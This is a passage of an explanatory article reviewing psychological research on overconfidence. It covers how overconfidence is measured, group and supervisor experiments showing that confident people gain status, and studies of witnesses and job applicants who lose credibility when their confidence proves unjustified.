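# Why overconfident people are rewarded with status and power

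## What overconfidence, status and power are, and how they are measured

Overconfidence is confidence that goes beyond what a person's ability or evidence warrants. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) notes that researchers have used it to explain wars, strikes, lawsuits, failed businesses and stock market bubbles. Overconfidence is common despite the harm it can do, and the status-enhancement account holds that this is because it helps people gain status. People can seldom see one another's ability directly, but they can see confidence, so a group that wants to follow its most able members may end up following its most confident ones.

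The theory is hard to test because "overconfidence" covers several different errors, "status" is easy to confuse with power, and the usual measures of overconfidence can rate someone who is too modest as overconfident.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy separated three errors that earlier researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is believing that one's performance or ability is better than it is, as when a student thinks she answered five quiz questions correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is believing that one ranks higher relative to others than one does, as when a student thinks she came top of her class but half her classmates did better. Overprecision is being surer that one's beliefs are correct than the evidence warrants. To measure it, researchers typically ask people to estimate a number, such as the length of the Nile, and to give a range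 that they are 90% sure contains the answer. In earlier studies, those ranges contained the answer less than half the time. Overprecision is therefore a failure of calibration, which is the match between how confident people say they are and how often they are right.

About 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted examined overestimation, 31% examined overprecision, and only 5% examined overplacement. Overplacement is the error most obviously connected with rank, and many other studies had examined it under the name "better-than-average effect".

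The three errors do not rise and fall together. In Moore and Healy's own experiment, 82 participants at Carnegie Mellon University took 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each, a third of them easy, a third medium and a third hard. Before and after each quiz, participants gave a probability for every possible score, both for themselves and for a randomly chosen earlier participant. The researchers then computed overplacement by taking the lead that each person believed she had and subtracting the lead she really had:

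overplacement = (expected own score − expected score of the other) − (actual own score − actual score of the other)

Someone who correctly estimates how much better she is than the other participant scores zero. The averages after each quiz, in quiz points, were as follows.

| Quizzes in Moore and Healy's experiment | Average score out of 10 | Overestimation | Overplacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8.86 | −0.22 | +0.48 |
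| Medium | 5.92 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Hard | 0.71 | +0.79 | −1.36 |

On hard quizzes, people overestimated their scores but wrongly thought they had done worse than others. On easy quizzes, both errors reversed.

In Moore and Healy's explanation, which does not rely on vanity, people finish a quiz with imperfect information about their own score and worse information about everyone else's. They therefore adjust their estimates of their own score towards what they expected beforehand, and adjust their estimates of others' scores further. Suppose everyone expects to score 5, but the quiz is so hard that everyone scores 1. A participant might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others, overestimating her score by one point and underplacing herself by one point. If the quiz is so easy that everyone scores 9, she might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, underestimating her score while believing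 that she did better than everyone else.

Overprecision did not reverse. On average, participants were 90.5% confident that their ranges contained the true score, but the ranges contained it 73.1% of the time. Confidence exceeded accuracy at every level of difficulty, which the theory does not explain.

The choice of test therefore matters a good deal in research on status. A hard test can lead many people to overestimate their scores while believing they rank below their peers. Evidence that one of these errors helps people gain status is weak evidence about the other.

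### Sincere belief and bluff

An overconfident person believes what she claims, unlike a bluffer. Two applicants with poor Spanish may both tell an interviewer that they are fluent, one because she believes it and the other knowing it is false. Their later behaviour can differ, since the bluffer knows which tests to avoid and the overconfident applicant may volunteer for them. Bluffing also matters in contests, where a rival may back down from a threat that its maker would never carry out.

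Psychologists have tried to use questionnaires to separate sincere exaggeration of one's good qualities from flattering self-presentation aimed at an audience. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, describe one with a scale for each. Scores on the two scales correlate only weakly, between 0.20 and 0.35, so people who sincerely overrate themselves are often not the ones who try to impress others.

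Experimenters can also use money to encourage honest answers. Moore and Healy paid participants up to $2 for each set of predictions, using a formula that paid the most, on average, when participants reported their honest beliefs. Participants who exaggerated to look good could therefore expect to earn less. Ordinary self-ratings carry no such penalty, so a study that relies on them may measure some bluffing as well as belief.

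### Status, power and two routes to rank

Status is the respect and influence that others in a group grant a person. Power is control over decisions or resources, usually through a position. A manager who approves the budget has power even if nobody respects them, and a colleague whom everyone consults before difficult decisions may have high status without any formal power.

Anthropologists and psychologists distinguish two ways to gain rank. Dominance relies on force or intimidation, and many other animals use it, including chimpanzees. Prestige is respect freely given for skill, and it seems to be unique to humans. One explanation is that people defer to experts in exchange for the chance to learn from them. Rank won by intimidation tends to be less stable, because followers can unite against the person who holds it.

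The status-enhancement account is mainly about prestige that a group grants because it wrongly believes someone is skilled. Overconfidence could also help people gain rank through dominance, if those who overrate their own strength press claims that others would rather concede than fight over. Ratings by teammates are evidence of status, while promotions and election victories are evidence of power. A person can have power without status, since a board can promote someone whose colleagues think little of him.

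### Measuring the excess

The most direct measure of overconfidence subtracts a person's actual score from her self-rating. A positive result means that she overrates herself, and a negative one that she underrates herself. The self-rating and the objective score must be on the same scale, and the objective score is often expensive to collect.

Many researchers use residuals instead. They fit a line that predicts people's self-ratings from their actual ability, then measure how far each person's self-rating lies above or below that line. Suppose the line is:

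predicted self-rank = 40 + 0.4 × actual rank

A person at the 50th percentile is predicted to place himself at the 60th. If he claims the 80th, his residual is +20, and he has overplaced himself by 30 points. A person at the 90th percentile is predicted to place herself at the 76th. If she claims the 85th, her residual is +9, so this method counts her as somewhat overconfident even though she ranks five points higher than she thinks. The residual measures how confident a person is compared with others of the same ability, so a positive residual does not always mean that she overrates herself.

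In *Identifying the Effects of Unjustified Confidence versus Overconfidence*, Parker and Stone (2010) use "overconfidence" for the gap between confidence and knowledge, and "unjustified confidence" for confidence with knowledge held constant. Their simulations show that the two measures can lead to different conclusions from the same kind of data. In *Thinking without knowing*, a study of confidence about blackjack strategy, the 118 participants were overconfident as a group: they were 80.1% confident on average but right only 62.0% of the time. The main analyses used unjustified confidence, however, because its hypotheses were about the effects of confidence that knowledge did not support.

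The distinction bears directly on what it means to reward overconfidence. Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2018), in *Why Condition-Based Regression Analysis (CRA) is Indeed a Valid Test of Self-Enhancement*, show that a simple correlation between the gap and some benefit can arise when only the self-rating matters and the gap itself does nothing. They propose estimating the two influences separately. Applied to status, their equation is:

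status = b₀ + b₁ × self-rating + b₂ × ability

A researcher can conclude that the gap between self-rating and ability itself raises status only if b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative. These signs would mean that people who rate themselves higher gain more status than others of equal ability, and that less able people gain more than others with the same self-rating.

Suppose that b₀ is zero, b₁ is 0.5 and b₂ is 0.2. Two people of ability 50 who rate themselves 80 and 60 receive 50 and 40 points of status. A third person, who has an ability of 80 and rates herself 80, receives 56. In this imaginary group, people gain status by rating themselves higher, but the accurate expert still receives more than the equally confident, less able person.

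Krueger, Heck and Asendorpf objected in 2017 that the regression approach, like earlier methods, confuses a high self-view with an excessive one. Humberg and colleagues reply that the objection applies to a test of the difference between b₁ and b₂, whereas their method requires both conditions. Their argument is the stronger one, but the full test is stricter than is necessary to support the status-enhancement account. Few people would expect a group to prefer the less able of two equally confident members, and a person can benefit from inflated confidence as long as b₁ is positive. However, b₁ could be positive mostly because able people gain when they stop underrating themselves, so a convincing study has to show that people continue to benefit as their confidence rises beyond what is accurate.

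Another approach needs no separate ability test. In the Over-Claiming Questionnaire, which Paulhus and colleagues developed, people rate from 0 to 6 how familiar they are with 150 names, events, books, scientific terms and other items. Thirty of the items are invented. On one list of this kind, "hydroponics" is a real term and "cholarine" is an invention. The scoring separates accuracy, which is how well a person tells real items from invented ones, from bias, which is a general readiness to claim familiarity. The bias index is roughly the average of how often a person claims to know real items and how often they claim to know invented ones. Someone who claims to know 60% of the real items and 10% of the invented ones has more accuracy and less bias than someone who claims to know 80% and 50%.

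In a preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated at 0.48 with IQ test scores, and bias correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Bias scores were also fairly stable over eight weeks. The questionnaire avoids the residual problem because real knowledge cannot justify a claim to be familiar with something that does not exist. However, it covers only claims to knowledge, and a false claim may be an honest memory error or a lie.

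*Individual differences in overconfidence* describes a newer test based on a similar principle. People complete an image task in which their estimates of their performance are unrelated to how well they do, so those who give high estimates are claiming skill without any basis.

### How chance can look like a benefit

Every test score contains some luck. People who score unusually low or high once tend to score closer to the average the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it can distort any measure that subtracts a test score from a self-rating.

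Luck affects the familiar finding that the worst performers overrate themselves most, because some low scorers had bad luck that they could not have allowed for in their forecasts. 1News' *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life* (2026) describes a reanalysis of data on several thousand participants that grouped people by their expectations instead of their scores. Those with high expectations performed better than the rest and were also more overconfident. If that holds generally, confidence is a real but inflated sign of ability, and people who follow it are not being foolish.

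Regression to the mean can also make overconfidence appear to help people when it does nothing. In 2007 Shin, Bjorklund and Beck asked children to predict how many words they would remember from a series of lists. The more overconfident children seemed to improve more, or decline less, and the researchers suggested that inflated confidence kept them trying. Hu, Zhao and colleagues repeated the study with 30 children aged six to eight and found the same pattern (*Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, 2026). But the highly overconfident group had started with lower recall, and by the later lists the two groups remembered about equally well.

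For example, two children can each remember six words on a typical list, and each predicts nine. On the first list, one has a bad day and recalls four, while the other recalls eight, so their overconfidence scores (predicted minus recalled) are +5 and +1. On a later list, both recall six. The child who scored as highly overconfident has improved by two words and the other has declined by two, although their beliefs and abilities were the same throughout.

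The Association for Psychological Science's *Inflated Confidence May Not Give Children a Learning Advantage After All* describes two ways Hu and colleagues tested this explanation. They first simulated four groups of 1,000 children, each under different assumptions. The 2007 method produced an apparent advantage even where overconfidence had no effect on learning. They then randomly assigned 64 children to be told, falsely, that a brain-reading device had shown their memory to be excellent or poor. The feedback changed the children's confidence, but recall changed by similar amounts in both groups. When the researchers analysed the same data with the 2007 method, the apparent advantage returned. An experiment with 64 children could miss a small real benefit, but the flaw in the 2007 method does not depend on sample size.

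Studies of status usually avoid this trap because they take the outcome from other people's judgements, not from a second round of the same test. But a capable person who does badly on a short test will look overconfident in the results, while teammates who have watched her work may respect her for skill that the test missed. The data would then seem to show that overconfidence is rewarded. Longer tests reduce this risk, and experiments that randomly raise or lower people's confidence largely remove it.

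### The claims to be tested

The status-enhancement account depends on three claims. The first is that overconfidence looks like competence. Observers infer ability from competence cues, such as speaking first or in a firm tone, and they often assume that the more confident person is more likely to be right, a rule of thumb called the confidence heuristic. The claim holds only if unfounded confidence produces much the same cues as well-founded confidence.

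The second claim is that overconfidence raises a person's rank. Someone can look competent without gaining influence, let alone a position of power. Anderson, Brion, Moore and Kennedy tested this step in 2012.

The last claim is that overconfident people keep their gains after others discover their overconfidence. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) acknowledge in *When overconfidence is revealed to others* that, in that earlier work, other people were unlikely to find out how able the confident person really was.

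## Group experiments on whether overconfidence earns status

Most of the experimental evidence that overconfidence raises a person's rank comes from students working together on small tasks. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson, Brion and colleagues, 2012) reports six studies, mostly on overplacement. The first three tested whether overconfident people gain more status, the fourth looked at how they behave, and the last two tested whether wanting status makes people overconfident.

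### Pairs and project teams

In the first study, 38 pairs of people placed cities on a map. The researchers measured overconfidence by comparing how well each person thought they had done with how well they had actually done, and partners rated each other's competence and status. Overconfident people received higher ratings on both, and overconfidence correlated with the ratings almost as strongly as real ability did.

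| Correlation in the map study | Competence, as rated by partner | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Real ability | 0.39 | 0.33 |

These correlations are modest, and the sample is small. Squaring the correlations shows that overconfidence accounted for about 7% of the variation in status, and ability accounted for about 11%. With 76 people, a correlation of 0.26 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.04 to 0.46. That range assumes that all 76 are independent cases, which is optimistic because partners rated each other. The study cannot show whether overconfidence or ability mattered more.

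Nor does it show that people preferred a deluded partner to an able one. The researchers used residuals, and the data would pass Humberg and colleagues' strict test only if ability lowered status among people with equal self-ratings. The correlations in the table allow a rough check. If r is the correlation between self-ratings and ability, then in standardised units:

effect of ability among people with equal self-ratings = 0.33 − 0.26 × r / √(1 − r²)

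The result is negative only if r, the correlation between self-rated and actual ability, is above about 0.79, and people seldom know their own ability that well. Between two equally confident partners, the abler one probably received more status. Anderson and colleagues accept the general point and say that overconfidence has no effect beyond that of confidence itself.

A short task with a stranger gives people little chance to discover that they have misjudged their partner. The second study therefore followed 243 MBA students who worked in teams for seven weeks. It measured overconfidence by over-claiming, and students who over-claimed more had higher status among their teammates. The study had a larger sample than the first, used real teams, and avoided the problem with residuals. But it did not randomly assign students to be overconfident, so those who over-claimed may have differed in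 other ways that win respect, such as being more sociable. Even after seven weeks, teammates may not know who is good at what, because a team usually hands in one joint project.

### Peers who were paid to judge accurately

Partners who rate each other's competence have no particular reason to be careful, but Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, paid students for accuracy. They visited 12 tutorial groups of first-year psychology and anthropology students at two London universities. Term had begun only three weeks earlier, and 71 of the 73 participants had known nobody in their group before they enrolled. After the first tutorial, students privately predicted the grade and rank that every participant, including themselves, would get on the next assignment, and earned £1 for each prediction that was exactly right. The lecturers marked the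 work without knowing whose it was.

The researchers defined self-deception as a student's predicted grade for herself minus her actual grade, and deception as her peers' median prediction minus the same actual grade. Because both measures subtract the same grade, an unexpectedly bad mark would raise both. The researchers therefore held the actual grade constant. Among students with the same grade, those who predicted higher grades for themselves also received higher predictions from their peers, on both measures and at both times.

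| Correlation between self-deception and deception, actual result held constant | Week one | Week six |
|---|---|---|
| Grades | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Ranks | 0.42 | 0.47 |

The average error in peers' predictions of a student's grade fell from 1.90 grades in week one to 1.27 in week six. But the link between those predictions and the student's opinion of herself did not weaken.

Lamba and Nityananda conclude that people who deceive themselves are better at deceiving others. But students and their peers could also have made the same mistake independently. A student who spoke well in the tutorial could reasonably expect a good grade, and peers who heard her could reasonably expect her to get one. If the assignment then tested something else, she would count as self-deceived and they would count as deceived, even though her belief had not influenced theirs. The data are consistent with this explanation,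 because week-one predictions of grades were almost unrelated to actual grades. The correlation was 0.03 for students' predictions of their own grades and −0.01 for their peers' predictions. Both groups predicted ranks better, with a correlation of 0.39 each.

The result for grades could also arise if students shared a guess about how generous the marking would be. In week one, students who overestimated their own grades tended to overestimate other people's too, with a correlation of 0.30. But a shared guess about marking cannot explain the result for ranks, because a student can move up a ranking only if somebody else moves down. The correlation for ranks was also higher than the one for grades.

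The study supports the claim that overconfident people look competent. It provides less evidence on whether overconfidence raises a person's rank, because the students predicted one another's marks and nobody asked them whom they respected or whose advice they followed.

### An experiment that changed people's confidence

In their third study, Anderson and colleagues manipulated confidence in 80 students to test whether confidence itself brings status. Half of the students received false feedback on their performance that preserved their inflated opinion of themselves, and the other half received feedback that corrected it. The students who remained overconfident gained more status.

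Because it was random who stayed overconfident, personality and skill cannot easily explain the difference in status. This makes the experiment the most important of the six studies for the status-enhancement account. It also makes the right comparison, between people who overrate themselves and people who see themselves more accurately.

But the researchers lowered confidence in half of the students and left it alone in the rest. The corrected students had just learned that they were worse at the task than they had thought, and people who have just had bad news may go quiet, hedge or leave decisions to others. This could explain some or all of the difference in status, in which case the experiment would show that a fresh disappointment lowers people's status and would provide little evidence about the benefits of overconfidence. A third group of students, who had judged themselves accurately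 from the start and so had no disappointment, would have helped to separate the effect of disappointment from that of overconfidence.

Eighty people is also a small sample. With 40 in each half, researchers have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is around 0.6 standard deviations or more, which is fairly large for social psychology. When a study this small does find a difference, the estimate tends to be too large.

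### Why overconfidence looks like competence

If confidence earns status, people must be able to see it. Anderson and colleagues' fourth study used lens analysis, named for the psychologist Egon Brunswik's comparison of visible behaviour to a lens through which observers view a trait they cannot see directly. Researchers code people's behaviour from videotape, then correlate each behavioural cue with the trait itself, such as real ability, and with the observers' judgement.

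Suppose talking time correlates at 0.5 with overconfidence and at 0.4 with how competent observers think someone is. Talking time on its own would then produce a correlation of about 0.20 (0.5 × 0.4) between overconfidence and perceived competence. If talking time were uncorrelated with actual ability, relying on it would not help observers identify able people.

The researchers coded videotapes of 120 people and found that overconfident members showed the cues that observers read as competence, while able members did not. *This Examined Life*, a paper on self-knowledge and relationships, lists a calm and relaxed manner and a confident, factual tone of voice among these cues. Overconfident people did not say they were good at the task, a claim that others could have refuted much more easily than a relaxed posture.

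This finding seems slightly at odds with the map study, where partners gave higher ratings to people with more real ability. If able people do not behave differently from others, it is unclear how their partners recognised them. The task probably let able people show their knowledge. Someone who knows where a city is can sometimes prove it by explaining which river or border it is near, and a partner who half remembers the answer will recognise it. When nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, observers have little to judge by except manner. Overconfidence should therefore earn the most status where answers are hardest to check, although the 2012 studies did not set out to test this.

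Researchers who study status in groups distinguish "task cues", such as upright posture and direct eye contact, from "dominance cues", such as staring or leaning forward to loom over someone. Observers take task cues as signs of ability and dominance cues as signs of a wish to control people by threat. Overconfident people in the videotapes gained status mainly by looking able, which fits the view that groups grant them prestige by mistake.

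If observers cannot tell justified confidence from overconfidence, people raised to be confident will have an advantage over equally able people who were not. *The Social Advantage of Miscalibrated Individuals* (2019) applies this reasoning to social class. It proposes that people from higher classes are more overconfident and therefore look more competent, which helps preserve the class hierarchy.

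### Confident people who already have power

The same cues still work after someone has a position of authority, and they can harm the group. *The downside of looking like a leader* (Locke and Anderson, 2015) reports three laboratory experiments on this with pairs of people.

In the first experiment, 86 students played either the manager or an employee of a struggling video shop. The researchers assigned the roles at random but told participants the choice reflected their work history. The manager would evaluate the employee and divide up any winnings from a $50 lottery. Judges watched recordings of the discussions and rated each person's eye contact, posture, loudness and overall confidence. The more confident the manager seemed, the smaller the employee's share of the talking (a standardised effect of −0.41). The employee's confidence had no clear effect on how much the manager spoke.

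This result is weaker than it looks, because two people's shares of a conversation add up to 100%. Confident managers may simply talk more, which would lower an employee's share even if she said as much as she would have otherwise.

The second experiment avoids much of this difficulty. A research assistant played the supervisor for all 69 participants and made the same scripted arguments each time. With some participants he sat up straight, looked them in the eye and spoke fluently, while with others he slumped, fidgeted and spoke quietly and hesitantly. Each pair had to choose the best of three job candidates, and the supervisor always argued for the worst one. The participant's private notes clearly showed this candidate's weaknesses, such as being an uninspiring speaker and often being late for meetings. When the researchers gave all the information to 21 other people, only one chose him.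 Every participant included in the analysis had privately preferred a different candidate from the supervisor's before the discussion.

Participants could hold out, and the pair would then report that it was undecided. Most of those who faced the confident supervisor gave in. A third experiment, with 75 students in the United Kingdom and a professional actor as the supervisor, produced even more deference. The actor also varied how open he seemed to other people's views. In the open version, he faced the participant, nodded while listening and asked what she thought. In the closed version, he turned partly away and offered to write down his own choice.

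| Participants who accepted the supervisor's bad choice | Confident supervisor | Unconfident supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Second experiment | 69% | 42% |
| Third experiment, open manner | 94% | 70% |
| Third experiment, closed manner | 90% | 65% |

In both experiments people also contributed less when the supervisor was confident. The measure of contribution combined their share of the talking, how often they mentioned facts that only they knew, and how hard they said they had pressed their points. When the supervisor also had an open manner, inviting other views as managers are often advised to do, people's contributions rose again, but they still deferred and agreed to the wrong candidate.

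Locke and Anderson argue that people held back because the confident supervisor seemed more competent. Participants in the second experiment rated him higher on competence, at 6.83 out of 9 compared with 5.58 for the unconfident version, but they also found him more threatening, at 3.81 compared with 2.76. In the statistical test of the two explanations, competence narrowly reached significance and threat narrowly missed it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people were responding only to apparent skill and not partly to intimidation.

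The experiments also share a weakness with the 2012 feedback study. The unconfident supervisor came across as much less confident than an ordinary person with ordinary doubts. In the second experiment, judges rated his confidence at 2.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.08 for the confident version. Without a moderately confident supervisor for comparison, we can't tell how much the confident one was rewarded for looking confident and how much the unconfident one was penalized for looking hopeless. The supervisor was also acting, so these studies show the effects that displaying unfounded confidence can have, whether or not the person displaying it actually feels confident.

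The experiments firmly establish that a confident manner can get a bad decision adopted even when someone has good evidence against it. A group that promotes overconfident people because they look competent may be less likely to hear from the members who could correct them.

### How overconfidence spreads through a group

People around an overconfident person might become more submissive and think less of their own abilities, as people often do when someone else behaves assertively. Or they might copy her and become overconfident too. Cheng, Anderson and Tenney (2021) tested both possibilities in six studies in *The social transmission of overconfidence*.

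The first experiment involved 104 students and a game also used in the 2012 paper. Participants looked at photographs of ten strangers and guessed how each stranger scored on ten personality traits. A guess counted as correct if it fell within half a point of the average rating given by the stranger and eight friends or co-workers. On average, participants got about 17 of the 100 guesses right, and their estimates of how they ranked had almost no relation to their actual rank (a correlation of 0.02).

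Each participant then spent 15 minutes working on new photographs with a randomly chosen partner. Afterwards, participants again estimated how well they had done in the first round, when they had worked alone. Their first-round answers had not changed, so a different estimate could only mean that they had changed their opinion of that work.

Before the partners met, their levels of overconfidence were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.12 that could easily be chance. After they had worked together, the correlation was 0.32. Partners slightly influenced each other. A person whose partner started out 20 percentile points more overconfident would end up about 3 points more overconfident, though the data are compatible with anything from almost nothing to about 6 points. People's own earlier opinion of themselves had more than three times as much effect as their partner's overconfidence.

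The later studies removed the conversation, because two people who enjoy working together might both come away feeling cleverer without either copying the other. In the second study, 425 people in Canada guessed strangers' weights from photographs after learning how another participant had ranked himself and how he had really ranked. They could therefore see when he had overrated himself, and the researchers rewarded accurate self-assessment. Across the experiments, seeing an overconfident peer made people more overconfident. The effect lasted for days, carried over to unrelated tasks and spread from one person to a second and then to a third. Participants were largely unaware of the effect, which occurred only when the peer belonged to their own group.

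Confident supervisors made people hold back, while confident peers made them think more highly of themselves. These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Locke and Anderson recorded how much people contributed in front of a boss who would be evaluating them, whereas Cheng and colleagues asked people privately what they thought of their own work after dealing with an equal. A junior employee could easily say very little in a meeting with a brash manager and still leave with a higher opinion of herself.

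Status is relative, so a person who stands out for her confidence loses some of her advantage if everyone around her becomes just as confident by imitating her. The group then also has fewer cautious members to object to a risky plan. Cheng and colleagues give the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed after taking growing risks and breaking many laws, and whose employees reportedly thought they were smarter than everybody else. One failed company is weak evidence, and the experiments measured self-ratings but not risk-taking or status.

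An older experiment that Cheng and colleagues discuss bears more directly on status. In 1993 Paese and Kinnaly gave people a knowledge test, showed them a fictitious peer's answers and stated certainty, and then let them retake the test. When the peer was very certain but often wrong, participants became more certain of their own answers, though they had also copied many of the peer's. They also rated this peer as more knowledgeable. Participants saw only the peer's answers and certainty on paper, with no face, posture or tone of voice, so stating certainty may be enough to make someone look competent.

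### Whether people become overconfident because they want status

If the status-enhancement account is right and overconfidence helps people gain status, those who want status most should be the most overconfident. In Anderson and colleagues' fifth study, people who desired status more were more overconfident about their performance relative to others. In the sixth, the researchers manipulated the desire for status and found that it promoted overconfidence.

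Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues (2026), in *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence*, repeated the fifth study as a registered report. A journal accepts the plan for such a study before the researchers know the results, so they cannot adjust the analysis to get a better answer and the journal cannot reject the paper because the answer is dull. As in the original study, people who wanted status more were more overconfident. On the original measure of desire for status, people who scored one standard deviation higher were on average 0.19 standard deviations more overconfident (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.28). On an alternative measure, the difference was 0.31 standard deviations (0.22 to 0.39).

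This is good evidence that the desire for status leads people to overrate themselves, but it isn't evidence that overrating themselves earns them status. People who want status might do it even if it never earned anyone respect.

The studies that did test the reward have not had the same scrutiny. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a public database of repeated studies, lists the 2026 paper as the only replication of *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence*. It lists no replication of the first four studies, which matter most for whether overconfidence earns status. Later work that supports them often involves the same people. Cameron Anderson, for example, co-wrote the 2012 paper, the experiments on confident supervisors and the studies of how overconfidence spreads. Lamba and Nityananda's tutorial study is valuable partly because a separate team carried it out, but it measured predicted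 grades and could not rule out that students and their peers were responding to the same performance.

The evidence that the desire for status is correlated with overconfidence is stronger than the evidence that it causes overconfidence. In a follow-up experiment, Mayiwar and colleagues placed people in either a competitive or a cooperative group setting, expecting competition to increase their desire for status and therefore their overconfidence. Competition did increase the desire for status, by about a third of a standard deviation, and people who wanted status more were more overconfident. But competition had no detectable direct effect on overconfidence.

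One possible reason is that the expected effect is easy to miss, since multiplying the two links (0.34 × 0.38) gives only about 0.13 standard deviations. Competition might also have made people more wary of their rivals, which would have cancelled out some of the increase. Or the desire for status may not cause overconfidence at all. The researchers randomly assigned the setting but not the desire, so the second link is still a correlation, and people who already think highly of themselves may want status because they believe they deserve it.

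Desire for status could also matter in a way that experiments with assigned partners cannot detect. Mayoral, Ronay and Oostrom (2024), in *Overconfidence and the pursuit of high-status positions*, examine how overconfidence relates to seeking such positions. If overconfident people put themselves forward more often, they will get more than their share of senior jobs even when the people choosing are not fooled. Some may also gain status through dominance instead of waiting for the group to admire them.

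## Experiments in which overconfident people are found out

In most of the group experiments, nobody told the members how able each of them was. If groups demote overconfident people as soon as they learn the truth, overconfidence could lose people more status than it gains them. Tests of this possibility seemed to contradict each other. People who turned out to be overconfident kept their standing in working groups, but in mock trials and hiring exercises, people who had been sure and wrong ended up below more modest rivals.

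### Groups that learned the true scores

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) had groups work together twice. The first time, members judged one another's status while knowing little about anyone's ability. The researchers then told each group its members' actual scores, and the members worked together and judged one another again.

The important outcome for the theory was net status, which is the status overconfident people gained in the first phase minus any they lost in the second. Someone can lose status when found out and still gain overall. Suppose overconfidence gives a woman six extra points of status before the scores arrive and leaves her two points below an accurate colleague afterwards. Over the two phases, she is four points up. If the group stays together for another two rounds and she remains two points down in each, her gain is gone. The net result therefore depends on how long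 people work together after the scores arrive, and a two-phase experiment can't show what it would be in a team that lasts for years.

*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) summarises these three studies. Some of the work measured existing overconfidence among members of real groups, and some had people display confidence through tone of voice and posture. In all three studies, confident people had higher status at first, and overconfident people ranked no lower than people who had judged themselves accurately, even after others received clear information about performance. Those who had displayed confidence through voice and posture still had more status and influence than others.

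A study can miss a penalty that exists, especially a small one. But that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because other researchers had found a penalty with fewer than 50 participants.

### Witnesses and job applicants who were sure and wrong

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), by Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues, reports two experiments in which people judged courtroom witnesses. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes both. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a theft on a university campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure of his testimony or admitted some uncertainty. In two versions he also made a mistake, saying the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

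Students believed a confident witness more than an uncertain one when he made no mistake, but less when he made one. An uncertain prosecution witness who made a mistake was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made none. That last comparison could easily have missed a real difference, because only about 12 students saw each version, but the reversal appeared again in the second experiment. In it, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. Then they found the uncertain witness more credible.

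Both witnesses had made the same kind of mistake, so participants were not simply marking people down for being wrong. Tenney's explanation, developed in her 2011 doctoral dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, is a "presumption of calibration". Listeners assume at first that other people know how much they know, so they think a confident speaker is probably right and it makes sense to follow her. Once they see that her confidence does not track her accuracy, they stop treating it as evidence that she is right. Tenney also found that people use evidence about calibration differently when they judge themselves, which may help explain why someone can notice overconfidence in others and miss it in themselves.

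On this account, people use the confidence heuristic by default and drop it when they have something better to go on. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney tested this account in 2008 with two more experiments on opposing witnesses to a car accident. A witness's credibility depended on whether she had been justified in believing what she said, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed.

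A witness can be confident and wrong but still justified. *Speaker trustworthiness* (2023) gives the example of an eyewitness who confidently identifies a car's passenger, not knowing that the passenger has an identical twin who is also a friend of the driver. The 2008 experiments suggested that people forgive this kind of confident mistake, and the 2023 study confirmed it. The 2023 study also tested speakers who were confident but right only by luck. For instance, security footage might show that the passenger had his back to the witness the whole time. Speakers who were right on weak evidence also lost trust.

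An error alone doesn't show that a person's confidence exceeded her evidence, although in everyday speech we call her overconfident if she was sure and turned out to be wrong. Participants who learned what evidence a speaker had seem to have understood the difference. They penalised something close to overprecision, even when the speaker's answer was correct.

Tenney and Spellman (2011) found a similar reversal in hiring. In *Complex Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, they asked people to act as recruiters for a swimming team or a company and assess hypothetical applicants. Recruiters at first preferred applicants who made very positive claims about themselves. Once they learned that an applicant had exaggerated a crucial skill, they passed him over, even though he was as skilled as the others. Applicants also did better by showing that they knew their own abilities than by being modest.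 The practical advice for applicants is therefore to be as positive about themselves as recruiters will find plausible.

Another line of research treats confidence as a kind of bet, and *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* sets out the reasoning. A speaker who says she is certain accepts responsibility for being right, and listeners can rely on her more because her reputation will suffer if she is wrong. A speaker who hedges risks less but is also less persuasive. According to *Speaker trustworthiness*, Vullioud and colleagues tested the penalty in 2017 and found that speakers who had been believed because they sounded confident suffered greater damage to their reputations when they proved wrong than those believed for other reasons, such as having been right before.

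In that comparison, both kinds of speaker had misled someone who trusted them, so annoyance at having followed bad advice can't fully explain the extra penalty for the confident speaker. But the cause could still be more ordinary than a broken commitment. One mistake leaves most of a good record intact, but it removes the only reason to trust a speaker who had nothing but her confidence to recommend her.

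### Plausible deniability

The witnesses and job applicants had said how sure they were or how good they were. People in the group studies seldom did this, and mostly showed their confidence in how they sat and spoke. Tenney joined Anderson and Moore, who had worked on the group studies, and two other researchers to test whether this difference explained the conflicting results.

Their explanation depends on plausible deniability, the ability to deny believably that one ever made a claim. If a colleague says she is 95% sure that a product will sell and it doesn't, everyone knows what she got wrong. If she only talks loudly and interrupts her rivals, nobody can tell whether she was 60% or 95% sure, or whether she was confident about the product at all rather than just a confident person. Other people can repeat her words but would struggle to describe her tone. And because she can't see her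 own face or posture, she can say she never meant to look confident.

Whether people can deny a claim doesn't depend only on whether they put it into words. Someone who nods firmly when asked a direct question has committed herself. A driver who asks a police officer whether there is some way to take care of the ticket can still deny having offered a bribe. If deniability is what protects overconfident people, they should lose that protection when their confident manner is clearly about something others can check.

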